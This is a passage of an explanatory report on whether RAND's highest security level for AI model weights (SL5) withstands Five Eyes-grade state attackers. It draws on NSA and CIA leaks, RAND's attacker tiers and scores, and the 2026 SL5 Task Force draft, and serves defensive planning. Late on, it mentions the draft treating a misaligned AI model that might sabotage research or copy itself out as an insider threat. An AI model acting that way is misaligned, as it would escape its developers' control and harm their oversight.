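# Are the highest security levels for AI model weights designed against Five Eyes-grade attackers?

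## What the leaks are and how far they can be trusted

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns during training. They are stored in a set of files, terabytes in size for the largest models, and anyone who has those files can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring, which work only on machines the developer controls. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, because the developer cannot reach it and the holder can duplicate it at will.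 By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

RAND defined a top tier of attackers, the world's most capable state hackers, and a security level for model weights designed to withstand them. Such agencies keep their capabilities secret, but a series of leaks from Western agencies since 2013 has given outsiders an unusually detailed record against which to assess the proposed defences.

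Most of that record concerns the Five Eyes, a signals intelligence alliance, which collects information from communications and other electronic signals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022) names the directorate's four partners: the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in the United Kingdom, the Communications Security Establishment in Canada and the Government Communications Security Bureau in New Zealand. The alliance grew out of the UKUSA Agreement, which no Australian prime minister saw until Gough Whitlam insisted in 1973, and which officials did not disclose to the public until 2005. Most of the leaked hacking material comes from the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which is not one of the five agencies. The material still bears on the whole alliance, because sheets in a leaked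 NSA catalogue carry a marking that clears them for release to all five countries. The marking shows that the partners could read about a tool, not that they had it.

An implant is covert software or hardware that gives an intruder lasting access to a device. Firmware is the built-in software that controls a hardware component. It runs beneath the operating system, so reinstalling the operating system does not change it. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the vendor and therefore unfixed. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. Interdiction means intercepting equipment in transit and altering it before it reaches the customer.

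### Five bodies of evidence

Edward Snowden, who worked for the NSA contractors Dell and Booz Allen Hamilton, gave internal NSA documents to journalists in June 2013. The US House Intelligence Committee (2016) spent two years on the case and estimated that he took 1.5 million classified documents. The committee is hostile to Snowden, who rejects parts of its report, including the allegation that he had contact with Russian intelligence (The Intercept, 2016). Both sides agree that the documents are real. The published documents date from March 2003 to April 2013. The earliest are internal newsletters, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) described in *More NSA Documents from the Snowden Archive*, and the latest are slides.

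On 29 December 2013 the German news magazine Der Spiegel published a product catalogue that an NSA unit called ANT had compiled for the agency's own hackers. The 49 published sheets date from 2008 and 2009 and include pictures, code names and unit prices from $0 to $250,000. *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014), a reprint of one of the magazine's articles, presented the catalogue as confirmation of back doors that people had speculated about for years. The NSA declined to comment, and the magazine never named its source. The journalist James Bamford searched Snowden's archive, found no reference to the catalogue and concluded that a second person had leaked it, although many readers had assumed the source was Snowden.

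Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) is based on malware recovered from victims, not on a leak. The Russian security company analyzed the malware and named the unknown operators for their love of encryption. It traced their activity back to 2001 and perhaps to 1996, and counted more than 500 victims in more than 30 countries. Kaspersky thought it was probably seeing only a small part of the whole, since one of the group's programs had reached version 13 and the company had samples from just four major versions. The newest platform it described was developed between 2008 and 2013.

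In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction what it said were Equation Group tools. It released one archive for free as a sample, with close to 300 megabytes of material for attacking firewalls (devices that filter traffic between networks), and asked for a million bitcoin for the password to another. *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, reported that the newest timestamp in the free archive was from October 2013. Further releases followed into 2017. Observers disagreed about how the files got out. Snowden suggested that a rival had taken them from a server that the NSA had used to stage attacks and failed to clean up. Bamford suggested instead that a second insider was responsible (Fortune, 2016).

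The CIA's files have the best-established origin of the leaks. WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing them on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. Its press release, which Common Dreams carried as *Vault 7* (2017), put the first part at 8,761 documents and files, and The Conversation dated them from 2013 to 2016. A month later the CIA still had not confirmed that they were genuine, according to Fortune (2017). But the CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which Senator Ron Wyden's office later published in redacted form, called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. It estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the network lacked the monitoring that would have shown what left it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced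 To 40 Years In Prison*, Schulte, a software developer at the CIA, copied the archive on 20 April 2016 and sent it to WikiLeaks. He was convicted of the theft in July 2022 and sentenced in February 2024 to 40 years in prison for that and other crimes.

### Who the Equation Group is

In 2015 Kaspersky did not name the country behind the Equation Group. A year later, Dark Reading's *'Strong Connection' Between Files Leaked By ShadowBrokers & The Equation Group* noted that the company had never confirmed that the group was the NSA, though other experts took this for granted. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* had already assumed that the NSA wrote the spyware, and discussed how the agency might have obtained hard drive makers' source code.

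At that stage the case rested on resemblances. The malware included a program that records keystrokes, code-named GROK, and Der Spiegel had published documents that mention a keylogger of that name. The ANT catalogue lists an implant for the firmware of hard drives from Maxtor, Samsung, Seagate and Western Digital, and the older of two drive modules that Kaspersky recovered covers the same four makes. That module is timestamped 2010, three years before the catalogue was published, so a copycat is unlikely if the timestamp is genuine. Shared attack code would have been weaker evidence, because the Equation Group itself had captured another group's exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and used it against government users in Afghanistan.

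The Shadow Brokers' files then provided two better links, one to the malware and one to the agency. Kaspersky's analysts reported on Securelist that more than 300 of the files contained an unusual version of two standard encryption routines. They had seen that version only in Equation Group malware, and they expressed a "high degree of confidence" in the connection. The version is unusual partly because its code subtracts a constant where most public versions add the constant's negative. A reader objected beneath the post that a common compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, makes this substitution automatically. If so, the trait is less distinctive than the analysts thought.

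The evidence linking the files to the agency is stronger. Snowden's documents include a draft NSA manual, from 2010 or later, that instructs operators to track one program's activity with a particular 16-character string. The Intercept (2016) published the manual that August and reported that the same string appears in 14 of the Shadow Brokers' files, in code associated with the same program. A forger would have needed access to the manual before it was published. Truthdig's *Edward Snowden Calls the Hack of NSA Hackers by ‘Shadow Brokers’* reproduces remarks made to the Washington Post by former NSA hackers, who also believed the files were genuine.

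Schneier (2016), in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*, concluded from the Snowden material that the files were real and that the Equation Group is the NSA. This conclusion is sensible but still an inference, because the NSA did not answer The Intercept's questions and the link between the leaked files and the malware Kaspersky studied still depends on the code comparison. The group may also have had partners. Kaspersky found that it had used two zero-day exploits before they appeared in the Stuxnet malware, and judged that the Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same team or working closely together. For measuring what a top-tier attacker could do, how the work was divided matters less than the fact that such an attacker had the tools.

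### Three grades of evidence

Claims drawn from this record differ in strength, and it helps to sort them into three grades.

Grade one is a capability listed in a catalogue or on a slide. The NSA sheet for DEITYBOUNCE, an implant for Dell servers, lists it as deployed and ready for immediate delivery, at a unit cost of $0. This shows that the agency's toolmakers were offering the implant to its hackers, but not how often it worked or against whom. Catalogues and slides can also exaggerate what a tool does, because people write them to attract orders or impress colleagues.

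Grade two is an operation that internal documents describe. In the April 2013 slides, which The Intercept published, the NSA recorded a break-in at the VIP division of Pakistan's National Telecommunications Corporation and the theft of more than 100 megabytes of data on a Hezbollah unit through a Lebanese internet provider. A named target and a measured amount of data are harder to exaggerate than a sales description. But the NSA was reporting on its own operations, and The Intercept's reporters used the word "boasts" for the presentation.

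Grade three is malware or hardware that outsiders have recovered and examined, such as the two modules Kaspersky found for rewriting hard drive firmware. Analysts could read the code to see what it does. They could also tell that its makers used it sparingly, because only a few victims turned up. Recovered code is good evidence of what a tool does but poor evidence of who made it. The letterhead on a catalogue sheet identifies the maker, but the sheet doesn't establish how well the tool works.

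Sometimes both kinds of evidence exist for one tool. One Vault 7 document is a change log for a CIA program called Fluxwire. The American security company Symantec had for years tracked a group it called Longhorn, which infected 40 targets in 16 countries, and had dated samples of one of the group's programs. In *Longhorn*, Symantec compared the samples with the log. New features appeared in the samples on or soon after the dates in the log. The log recorded a change of compiler on 25 February 2015, and a sample built that day reflected it. Fortune noted that Symantec, following its usual policy, did not formally name the CIA, but the company had little doubt that the documents and the attacks came from one group.

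The hard drive implant in the ANT catalogue and the program in the NSA manual were similarly confirmed. The three matches are a good reason to take unconfirmed entries seriously, but they are not a fair sample, because a tool that never worked would leave nothing for outsiders to find.

### A dated minimum

Most of the NSA material dates from about 2008 to 2013 and the CIA's stops in 2016, so none of it is direct evidence of what any agency can do today. Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* quotes a warning from Der Spiegel's journalists, who even at the time described the catalogue as out of date, with some entries for products no longer on the market, and as very likely far from complete. Anyone who treats it as a current inventory will count obsolete tools and miss those that came later.

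The record is more useful as a minimum estimate of what these attackers can do. Where it allows a comparison over time, the tools improved. The 2010 version of a drive module described by Kaspersky could reprogram six categories of drive, and the 2013 version could reprogram twelve. Der Spiegel's *NSA's Secret Toolbox* noted that the catalogue often mentions systems planned for a future release.

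The leaks also may not have included the best of what existed. The CIA's investigators judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the better-protected folder of finished tools, partly because it kept publishing older versions when that folder held newer ones that were easier to exploit. The public record contains only the thefts that someone chose to reveal. The investigators admitted that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and published nothing, the agency might still have been unaware of its loss.

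The minimum holds for kinds of attack, but much less for particular tools, because exposure ruins them. The U.S. Department of Justice stated that the Vault 7 disclosures "immediately and profoundly damaged" the CIA's ability to collect foreign intelligence, and manufacturers fix the flaws they learn about. An implant written for a 2008 server proves that an agency could reach that layer of that machine. Whether it could do the same to a server built today depends on what defenders have changed since, and they do not always make changes quickly. Schneier noted that when Cisco checked the Shadow Brokers' files in 2016, it recognised several flaws in its products that it had patched years earlier and found one that it had not known about, nearly three years after the newest timestamp in the archive.

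## RAND's top attacker tier and the security level built to meet it

Whether an old spying tool still matters depends on today's defences. For model weights, a common starting point is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which defines five tiers of attacker "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied the attacker tiers to the research ideas behind the models, which can leak in a brief conversation.

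### Five tiers of attacker

RAND defined each tier by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The figures are rough ceilings.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
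| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

An OC4 team includes hackers, people who recruit human sources and people who carry out physical operations. A state provides it with legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimated that the top countries can run more than 100 operations on this scale a year. OC5 has ten times the people and a hundred times the money. It also has expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, as well as infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades.

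The tiers grade operations, so the same agency can appear in more than one tier. The NSA could mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how much it wanted the result. A company that wants to know whether it is safe from a particular agency therefore has to guess how high a priority it is for that agency. RAND thought that even the most advanced states run OC5 operations infrequently. The expense may be the reason. By RAND's figures, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and one operation at the $1 billion ceiling would cost about a quarter of that, though spread over several years.

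Even so, the budget understates such an attacker's capabilities because it leaves out everything the agency built beforehand. A state that already owns the tools pays only to use them again. Nevo and colleagues warned against judging an attack's difficulty by the cost of developing it from scratch, as people do when they quote the price of a browser flaw.

### The wording of SL5

RAND defines each security level by the attacker tier it should withstand. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of their operations. SL4, for example, should likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND uses weaker wording for SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable of these institutions.

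"Plausibly" is weaker than "likely", and the definition concerns what someone could claim about the system, which is an easier standard to meet than one about what the system would do. "Most" also allows some top-priority operations to succeed, and a single success is enough to steal a model's weights.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, RAND omits these qualifications and describes SL5 simply as a system protected from such operations. The abstract of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 document that takes the term from RAND, includes "plausibly" but not the limit to most operations.

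### From interviews to scores

The researchers interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government national security specialists in information security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. They used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at model weights. The vectors fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover.

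The researchers listed an attack vector if they found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. Because of the last rule, the list includes some advanced state techniques that a study based only on documents would have missed.

The experts then scored every vector for every tier from 1 to 5. Each score stands for a range of probability that a single operation succeeds:

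- 1: up to 20 percent
- 2: 20 to 40 percent
- 3: 40 to 60 percent
- 4: 60 to 80 percent
- 5: more than 80 percent

RAND collected initial estimates from experts, showed them provisional results and brought them together in workshops. It discarded any claim that a vector was infeasible for a tier if known cases contradicted it. The published score is a rounded "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The table gives one score per cell, with no spread, so a 3 could mean that everyone said 3 or that some said 1 and others 5.

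The experts counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A score of 5 is therefore a much weaker claim than an 80 percent chance of theft. The scores can also understate the risk, because they cover one operation and a patient attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about two times in three. Neither effect is small, and RAND did not combine the scores into an overall probability of losing the weights.

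RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong at which level. A defence against an attack vector goes into the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 on that vector. For example, side-channel attacks extract information from a machine's by-products, such as its power use, sound or radio emissions. They score 1 for the three lower tiers and 2 for OC4, so by this rule defences against them begin at SL4.

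Applied to the whole table, the rule assigns almost nothing to SL5. Of the 38 vectors, 29 already score above 1 at OC3 or below. Eight more do so at OC4, and only one, military takeover, at OC5. Most of the difference between SL4 and SL5 must therefore come from elsewhere. RAND says it adjusted the levels through repeated consultation, taking into account how measures interact and how much redundancy a system needs. It described the results as informed by expert insight "rather than directly implied by the previous steps". The SL5 measures may still be the right ones, but RAND did not calculate them from the OC5 scores.

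### The leaks behind the estimates

Nevo and colleagues backed their list of vectors with hundreds of real cases, and some of the most important came from leaks at Western agencies. To show the scale of state hacking, they cited a 2013 Washington Post report, based on leaked documents, that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The agencies also planned to place millions of implants. The count fits RAND's estimate of more than 100 OC4 operations a year, although we can't tell from it how large any of the 231 was.

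RAND's discussion of zero-days cited EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA reportedly discovered years before the public knew of the underlying flaw. It also cited the Vault 7 files as evidence that the CIA held unpublished flaws in phones, personal computers, routers and web browsers at the same time. That breadth matters for defining the upper tiers because, RAND argued, defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different problem from defending against one with two. The better-supplied attacker can also defeat the monitoring software and the backup defences.

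The evidence on backdoors, which are weaknesses deliberately built into a product, also largely involves these agencies. RAND lists Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in which the NSA reportedly planted a backdoor, and Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher machine maker secretly owned by the CIA and German intelligence. The two services used the company to obtain classified information from dozens of countries over decades.

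An older case best supports the phrase "years ahead of the (public) state of the art". Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, became public in the late 1980s. IBM had found it by 1974, and the NSA already knew of it then, which put both well over a decade ahead of the public. The agency used its knowledge to strengthen a cipher and kept quiet about the method.

RAND drew this material mostly from press reports and histories, not from the leaked documents themselves. Those sources were enough for its purpose, which was to show that a kind of attack exists. Such cases cannot show how likely an attack is, and any bias in them is probably towards understating the threat. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore thought it prudent to allow that its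 assessment might underestimate the threat.

### A top-tier attacker against an ordinary company

The most important condition on the scores is that RAND told its experts to imagine the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences.

Such a company has a firewall and antivirus software. Its passwords are often eight characters long, and it may use text messages for two-factor authentication. It keeps its weights mainly with a standard cloud provider and normally installs software updates within two weeks. Its security team may be one person. Against such a company, OC5 gets the top score on 20 of the 38 vectors, and OC4 on nine.

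For an SL5 site, the table is most useful as a set of upper limits, not as predictions, since a stronger defence should not make an attack easier. Low scores are therefore more likely to hold there than high ones. A score of 5 for bribery, for example, means that a leading intelligence agency would very probably find someone useful to bribe at an ordinary company. The same agency might achieve less at an SL5 site, where nobody may be alone with the machines and no employee can copy the weights.

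The experts made one exception to the SL1 assumption. Where a vector consists of overcoming a particular defence, they assumed that the victim had that defence. Nevo and colleagues published the following scores for the three upper tiers, and some are for vectors of this kind.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
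| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Intentional backdoors in access control | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Supply chain: services and equipment | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain: outside code and infrastructure | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain: vendors with access to information | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first two rows matter most because SL5 relies on isolated networks and tamper-resistant hardware to protect the weights. In 2024 the experts gave an OC5 operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting across an air gap and a 40 to 60 percent chance of breaking into hardware built to resist physical attack. These are the closest figures in RAND's table to an estimate of how OC5 would fare against an SL5 defence, but they are still far from one, because RAND assumed an isolated system with frequent USB stick transfers in a company whose other defences were at SL1. A real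 SL5 site should resist both attacks better, but the study gives no basis for estimating how much better.

From OC4 to OC5, six vectors gain two points, and the rest gain one or none. The six are crossing the air gap, staging an armed break-in, defeating locks and alarms, planting a trained agent as a job candidate, gaining leverage over the company itself, and winning the secret cooperation of its leaders. OC4 already scores 4 or 5 on most attacks through software flaws, so there was little room for improvement. In the experts' view, a top-priority operation mainly adds better access to buildings, people and isolated machines.

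The score of 2 for intentional backdoors looks surprisingly low given the NSA's history. This is partly because RAND restricted the vector to flaws planted in the systems that control access, such as encryption and login procedures, and put most other tampering under supply chain attacks, where OC5 scores 4 or 5. The boundary is blurred, since RAND cited Crypto AG as an example of both an intentional backdoor, which scores 2, and a supply chain attack that scores 5.

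The score of 2 also reflects how few organisations can carry out the attack. RAND thought planting a backdoor in widely used infrastructure extremely difficult for anyone without influence over standards or products, which left a small number of states and a somewhat larger number of technology companies. Even the NSA had had mixed success. But RAND was inconsistent about whose ability the scores measure: the note under the table refers to an arbitrary actor in the tier, while the accompanying explanation refers to the actor most capable of the attack. If the note is correct, 2 is probably too low for the NSA, which has more experience with such backdoors than most members of the tier.

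### The main measures at SL4 and SL5

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Up to SL3, a developer can meet many of the requirements with good commercial practice, strict limits on who can reach the weights and a serious programme against insider threats. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at any security-critical point, which changes how a developer has to build a data centre.

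An SL4 developer keeps the weights on machines that are physically separate from the outside world except for a few specified connections. Simple special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code handles those connections, and the developer caps how much data can leave. The developer uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the processor. It also bans phones and other devices near the machines and audits the code in its hardware. Automated tests check the isolation by repeatedly trying to send data out. The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience with capable state hackers. Protection against TEMPEST attacks, which spy on a machine through its unintended emissions, covers only the simplest kinds.

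SL5 offers two ways to store weights. One is a completely isolated network, which information leaves only rarely and after several people approve. RAND expected developers to use this network for training and much of their research. The other, which RAND proposed for models in use by customers, is a device modeled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds secret keys and uses them without releasing them. The AI version would hold the weights and could run or fine-tune the model, but could not output the weights.

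Several further measures surround both options:

- Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone.
- Inspectors check devices frequently, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables.
- Engineers formally verify critical hardware, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification.
- The developer builds its own hardware and software or gets them from extremely reliable sources, such as those that the national security community recommends.
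- A dedicated team searches for zero-days in the developer's own systems.
- Senior officials and staff with access to sensitive material receive physical protection and counterintelligence support.

RAND also raised the required number of independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. The whole system should have protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive Top Secret information.

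Only some of this is specific enough to build from. RAND called for the tamper-proof enclosure to meet level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard that has only four levels. It added that conforming to the standard might not be enough and that developers should ask national security agencies for specialised guidance. The national security community would therefore both advise on the enclosure and recommend the suppliers, which is reassuring against a foreign attacker but less reassuring if the attacker is a Five Eyes agency.

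### Out of reach in 2024, and disputed

RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and expected that the full set of measures would need help from the national security community. It judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Nevo and colleagues suggested that developing and installing the missing measures might take about five years.

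RAND said it had avoided solutions that required novel research. The device for serving models to customers barely fits that description and was the least developed part of SL5. RAND knew of no existing version and left open how such devices would exchange weights during training, how a developer would copy weights from one to another, and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the model's responses. An isolated network needs no new invention, but a developer can't earn money from customers who can't reach the model, so the device is the most commercially important part of SL5.

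Confidential computing was closer to use, and the experts overwhelmingly agreed on its value. RAND called it feasible in the near term, though not ready for production in mid-2024. The versions then available for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, did not protect against physical attack, which is a serious omission against an OC5 attacker who can reach the hardware.

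The experts disagreed fundamentally about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already suffice against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, most of the spending on SL4 and SL5 is unnecessary. If the second is right, that spending protects against lesser attackers but does little against the OC5 operations that SL5 is meant to counter.

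Opinions converged on SL1 and SL2, differed in detail on SL3 and diverged more at higher levels. They were closer on ordinary hacking than on physical access, supply chains and human spies, where there is less academic research and fewer attackers operate. Side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days were especially contentious. These are also areas where the leaked record is most useful.

Experts disagreed about the practical burden of some measures as well as their security value. Some insisted that weights could not be safe unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered output caps extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. RAND adopted the caps anyway, so a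 measure's inclusion in the benchmark does not mean that experts agreed on it.

### Definition, match and test

A claim that SL5 protects against the best attackers in the world combines three questions, and the evidence for each is different.

RAND's top attacker tier, OC5, is largely defined at Five Eyes grade. It combines very large resources with interception, physical operations, human spies and decades of accumulated access, and RAND drew on exposed NSA and CIA operations to show what such attackers do. Its staffing and budget are generous compared with those of any single operation in the leaks described so far. The main reservation is that RAND wrote mostly about a foreign state stealing weights in secret, and warned that companies whose own intelligence services operate against targets at home would have a significantly harder time. RAND's tiers also describe individual institutions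 and leave out what an alliance gains by sharing the work.

The study cannot settle whether the SL5 measures would stop an OC5 attacker, because its scores describe a less secure target and the measures rest on expert judgement. Each defence has to be assessed against one capability at a time, since no single answer is likely to fit all 38 vectors. An output cap may greatly hinder someone copying files over a network but do nothing to stop someone who carries off the machine. For military takeover, the one vector that becomes feasible only at OC5, the closest measure on the SL5 list is armed guards.

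Nobody could have tested the complete set of SL5 measures in 2024, because no SL5 system existed. RAND's benchmarks require testing by hired attackers, who from SL4 up must have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Such testing would find many mistakes, but it would fall well short of a trial against OC5, which in RAND's definition involves 1,000 specialists working for years with methods the public does not know about. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes an architecture for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the level.

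## The 2026 designs for Security Level 5 and what AI companies commit to

RAND's description of SL5 was a long list of measures, some of which no existing product could meet. In 2026 two groups turned the list into designs. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit effort involving AI companies, data centre operators and security specialists, drafted requirements for an entire AI research operation. RAND designed a facility that only runs finished models. Neither design has been built, and the leading AI companies' published commitments fall short of both.

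### A draft written with the companies' help

The Task Force began work in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology. A year later it published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The Task Force's technical side has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government security specialists and data centre operators. A second group, made up of executives and national security leaders, gave strategic direction.

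In its acknowledgements, the Task Force thanked Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security; Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's former head of security; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. It cautioned that being named does not imply endorsement. The companies' security staff helped shape the design, but their employers have not agreed to build it. The Task Force did not indicate which requirements, if any, reflect Joyce's knowledge of what a Five Eyes agency can do.

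The attacker in the draft is effectively OC5, since the Task Force repeated RAND's figures for people, time and money. The Task Force named no country, so the definition as written covers an allied agency as well as a hostile one.

The Task Force had in mind a developer whose models can almost carry out AI research by themselves. It argued that a company at that stage gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption removes the main commercial objection to RAND's isolated network, which is that paying customers can't reach it. If companies still depend on selling access to their best models, few will want to move those models onto such a network.

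Besides weights, the draft covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could use to corrupt a model, and outputs that a rival could use to imitate one. The Task Force wants to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. But each company decides which of its models count as "covered models" that need SL5 protection, so a company could follow the standard and still leave out an important model.

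### Two boundaries

The outer boundary surrounds what the Task Force calls the SL5 Network, where staff develop, train and internally use models. This network has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, including a remote office in a city such as San Francisco, as long as every site meets the full requirements. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose it.

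This air gap is looser than the term suggests. The protected network exchanges no traffic with outside networks, but its own traffic leaves the secure buildings and depends on encryption to stay isolated over long distances.

The inner boundary surrounds the Weight Enclaves. Any system that needs direct access to protected weights has to be inside one, whether it trains, runs or fine-tunes the model or studies its internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may program interactively. Researchers, and AI models running experiments, can run less thoroughly reviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network. The Task Force divided the network this way to apply strict rules to the weights without slowing down all other research.

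The Task Force describes the enclaves as air-gapped too, although data has to cross their boundary. Staff send code in and the model's answers come out. An output cap limits how much data can leave, on the assumption that weights are much larger than anything the enclave normally needs to send. The Task Force acknowledged that a company would need other controls if this were not true, and it has not yet proposed a figure for the cap. With a cap of one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file could leave in less than 12 days, but at a hundredth of that rate it would take more than three years.

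Anything too large for the cap travels on encrypted physical media. Outside data, such as new training material, arrives in a physically separate staging area and enters the internal systems only after screening. An SL5 site would therefore take in outside data regularly even though it had no outside connection.

### Five streams of requirements

The Task Force sorted its requirements into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. The two boundaries make up most of the network stream.

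The draft's physical security requirements draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for rooms where officials handle especially sensitive intelligence. All the SL5 Network's equipment goes in "Red Zones", which have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against TEMPEST attacks and no wireless devices. An official body accredits the government's rooms, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the Red Zones. The Task Force is unsure whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

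The machine stream concerns AI accelerators, such as GPUs. An accelerator should protect the model even if an attacker controls the host computer, taps the wires between chips or attacks the chip itself. It would need a root of trust (a hardware component that the system's other security checks depend on) and attestation (signed proof of what the chip is running).

Current commercial chips do not meet this part of SL5. According to the Task Force, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial suppliers still do not try to defend against physical attack. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not need to trust the main processor, which suggests that chips can work without that dependence. But chip makers need years to add such features, and AI companies cannot add them after delivery, so this part of SL5 is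 largely outside the companies' control.

The personnel stream assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at the higher levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.

Supply chain security is the least developed stream. For ten of the draft's roughly 40 controls, the Task Force begins its guidance by telling companies to apply NIST SP 800-161, the US government's general guidance on supply chain risk. It added more specific demands for accelerators, such as testing a sample before acceptance. RAND's experts gave OC5 the top score for supply chain attacks through both equipment and outside code, though they assumed the target was an ordinary company. Judging by those scores, supply chain security is where an SL5 design needs to go furthest beyond normal practice,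 but the draft mostly repeats normal practice there.

### An overlay with most of the controls still to come

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of these blanks for one kind of system and adds guidance, while the original text stays in force. For example, one control restricts unescorted entry to people with a suitable clearance and lets the organisation choose which clearance. The Task Force filled that blank with its own highest sensitivity level. Many high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so they can quickly see what SL5 would add.

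The Task Force limited version 0.1 to measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing new skills within the organisation, because a company cannot add them at short notice. It stated that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security standards. It plans to build the full overlay on the US Department of Defense's Impact Level 6, which is for cloud systems holding information classified up to Secret. RAND had asked for the protection given to the most sensitive Top Secret information, so the overlay will have to add protection beyond Impact Level 6.

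The draft omits several measures on RAND's SL5 list, including armed guards, formal verification of critical hardware and a dedicated team searching for zero-days, though later versions may add them. The Task Force also considers a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out, an insider threat, but it has not yet written measures specifically against one. A company could therefore satisfy everything in version 0.1 and still be well short of SL5.

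The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for the models it has in mind. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that its systems could plausibly fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The Task Force itself wrote on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that on the default path AI research would likely reach the automation threshold before anyone achieved SL5.

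### Three open questions

The Task Force singled out three uncertainties with large consequences for the design. One is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without the government's help.

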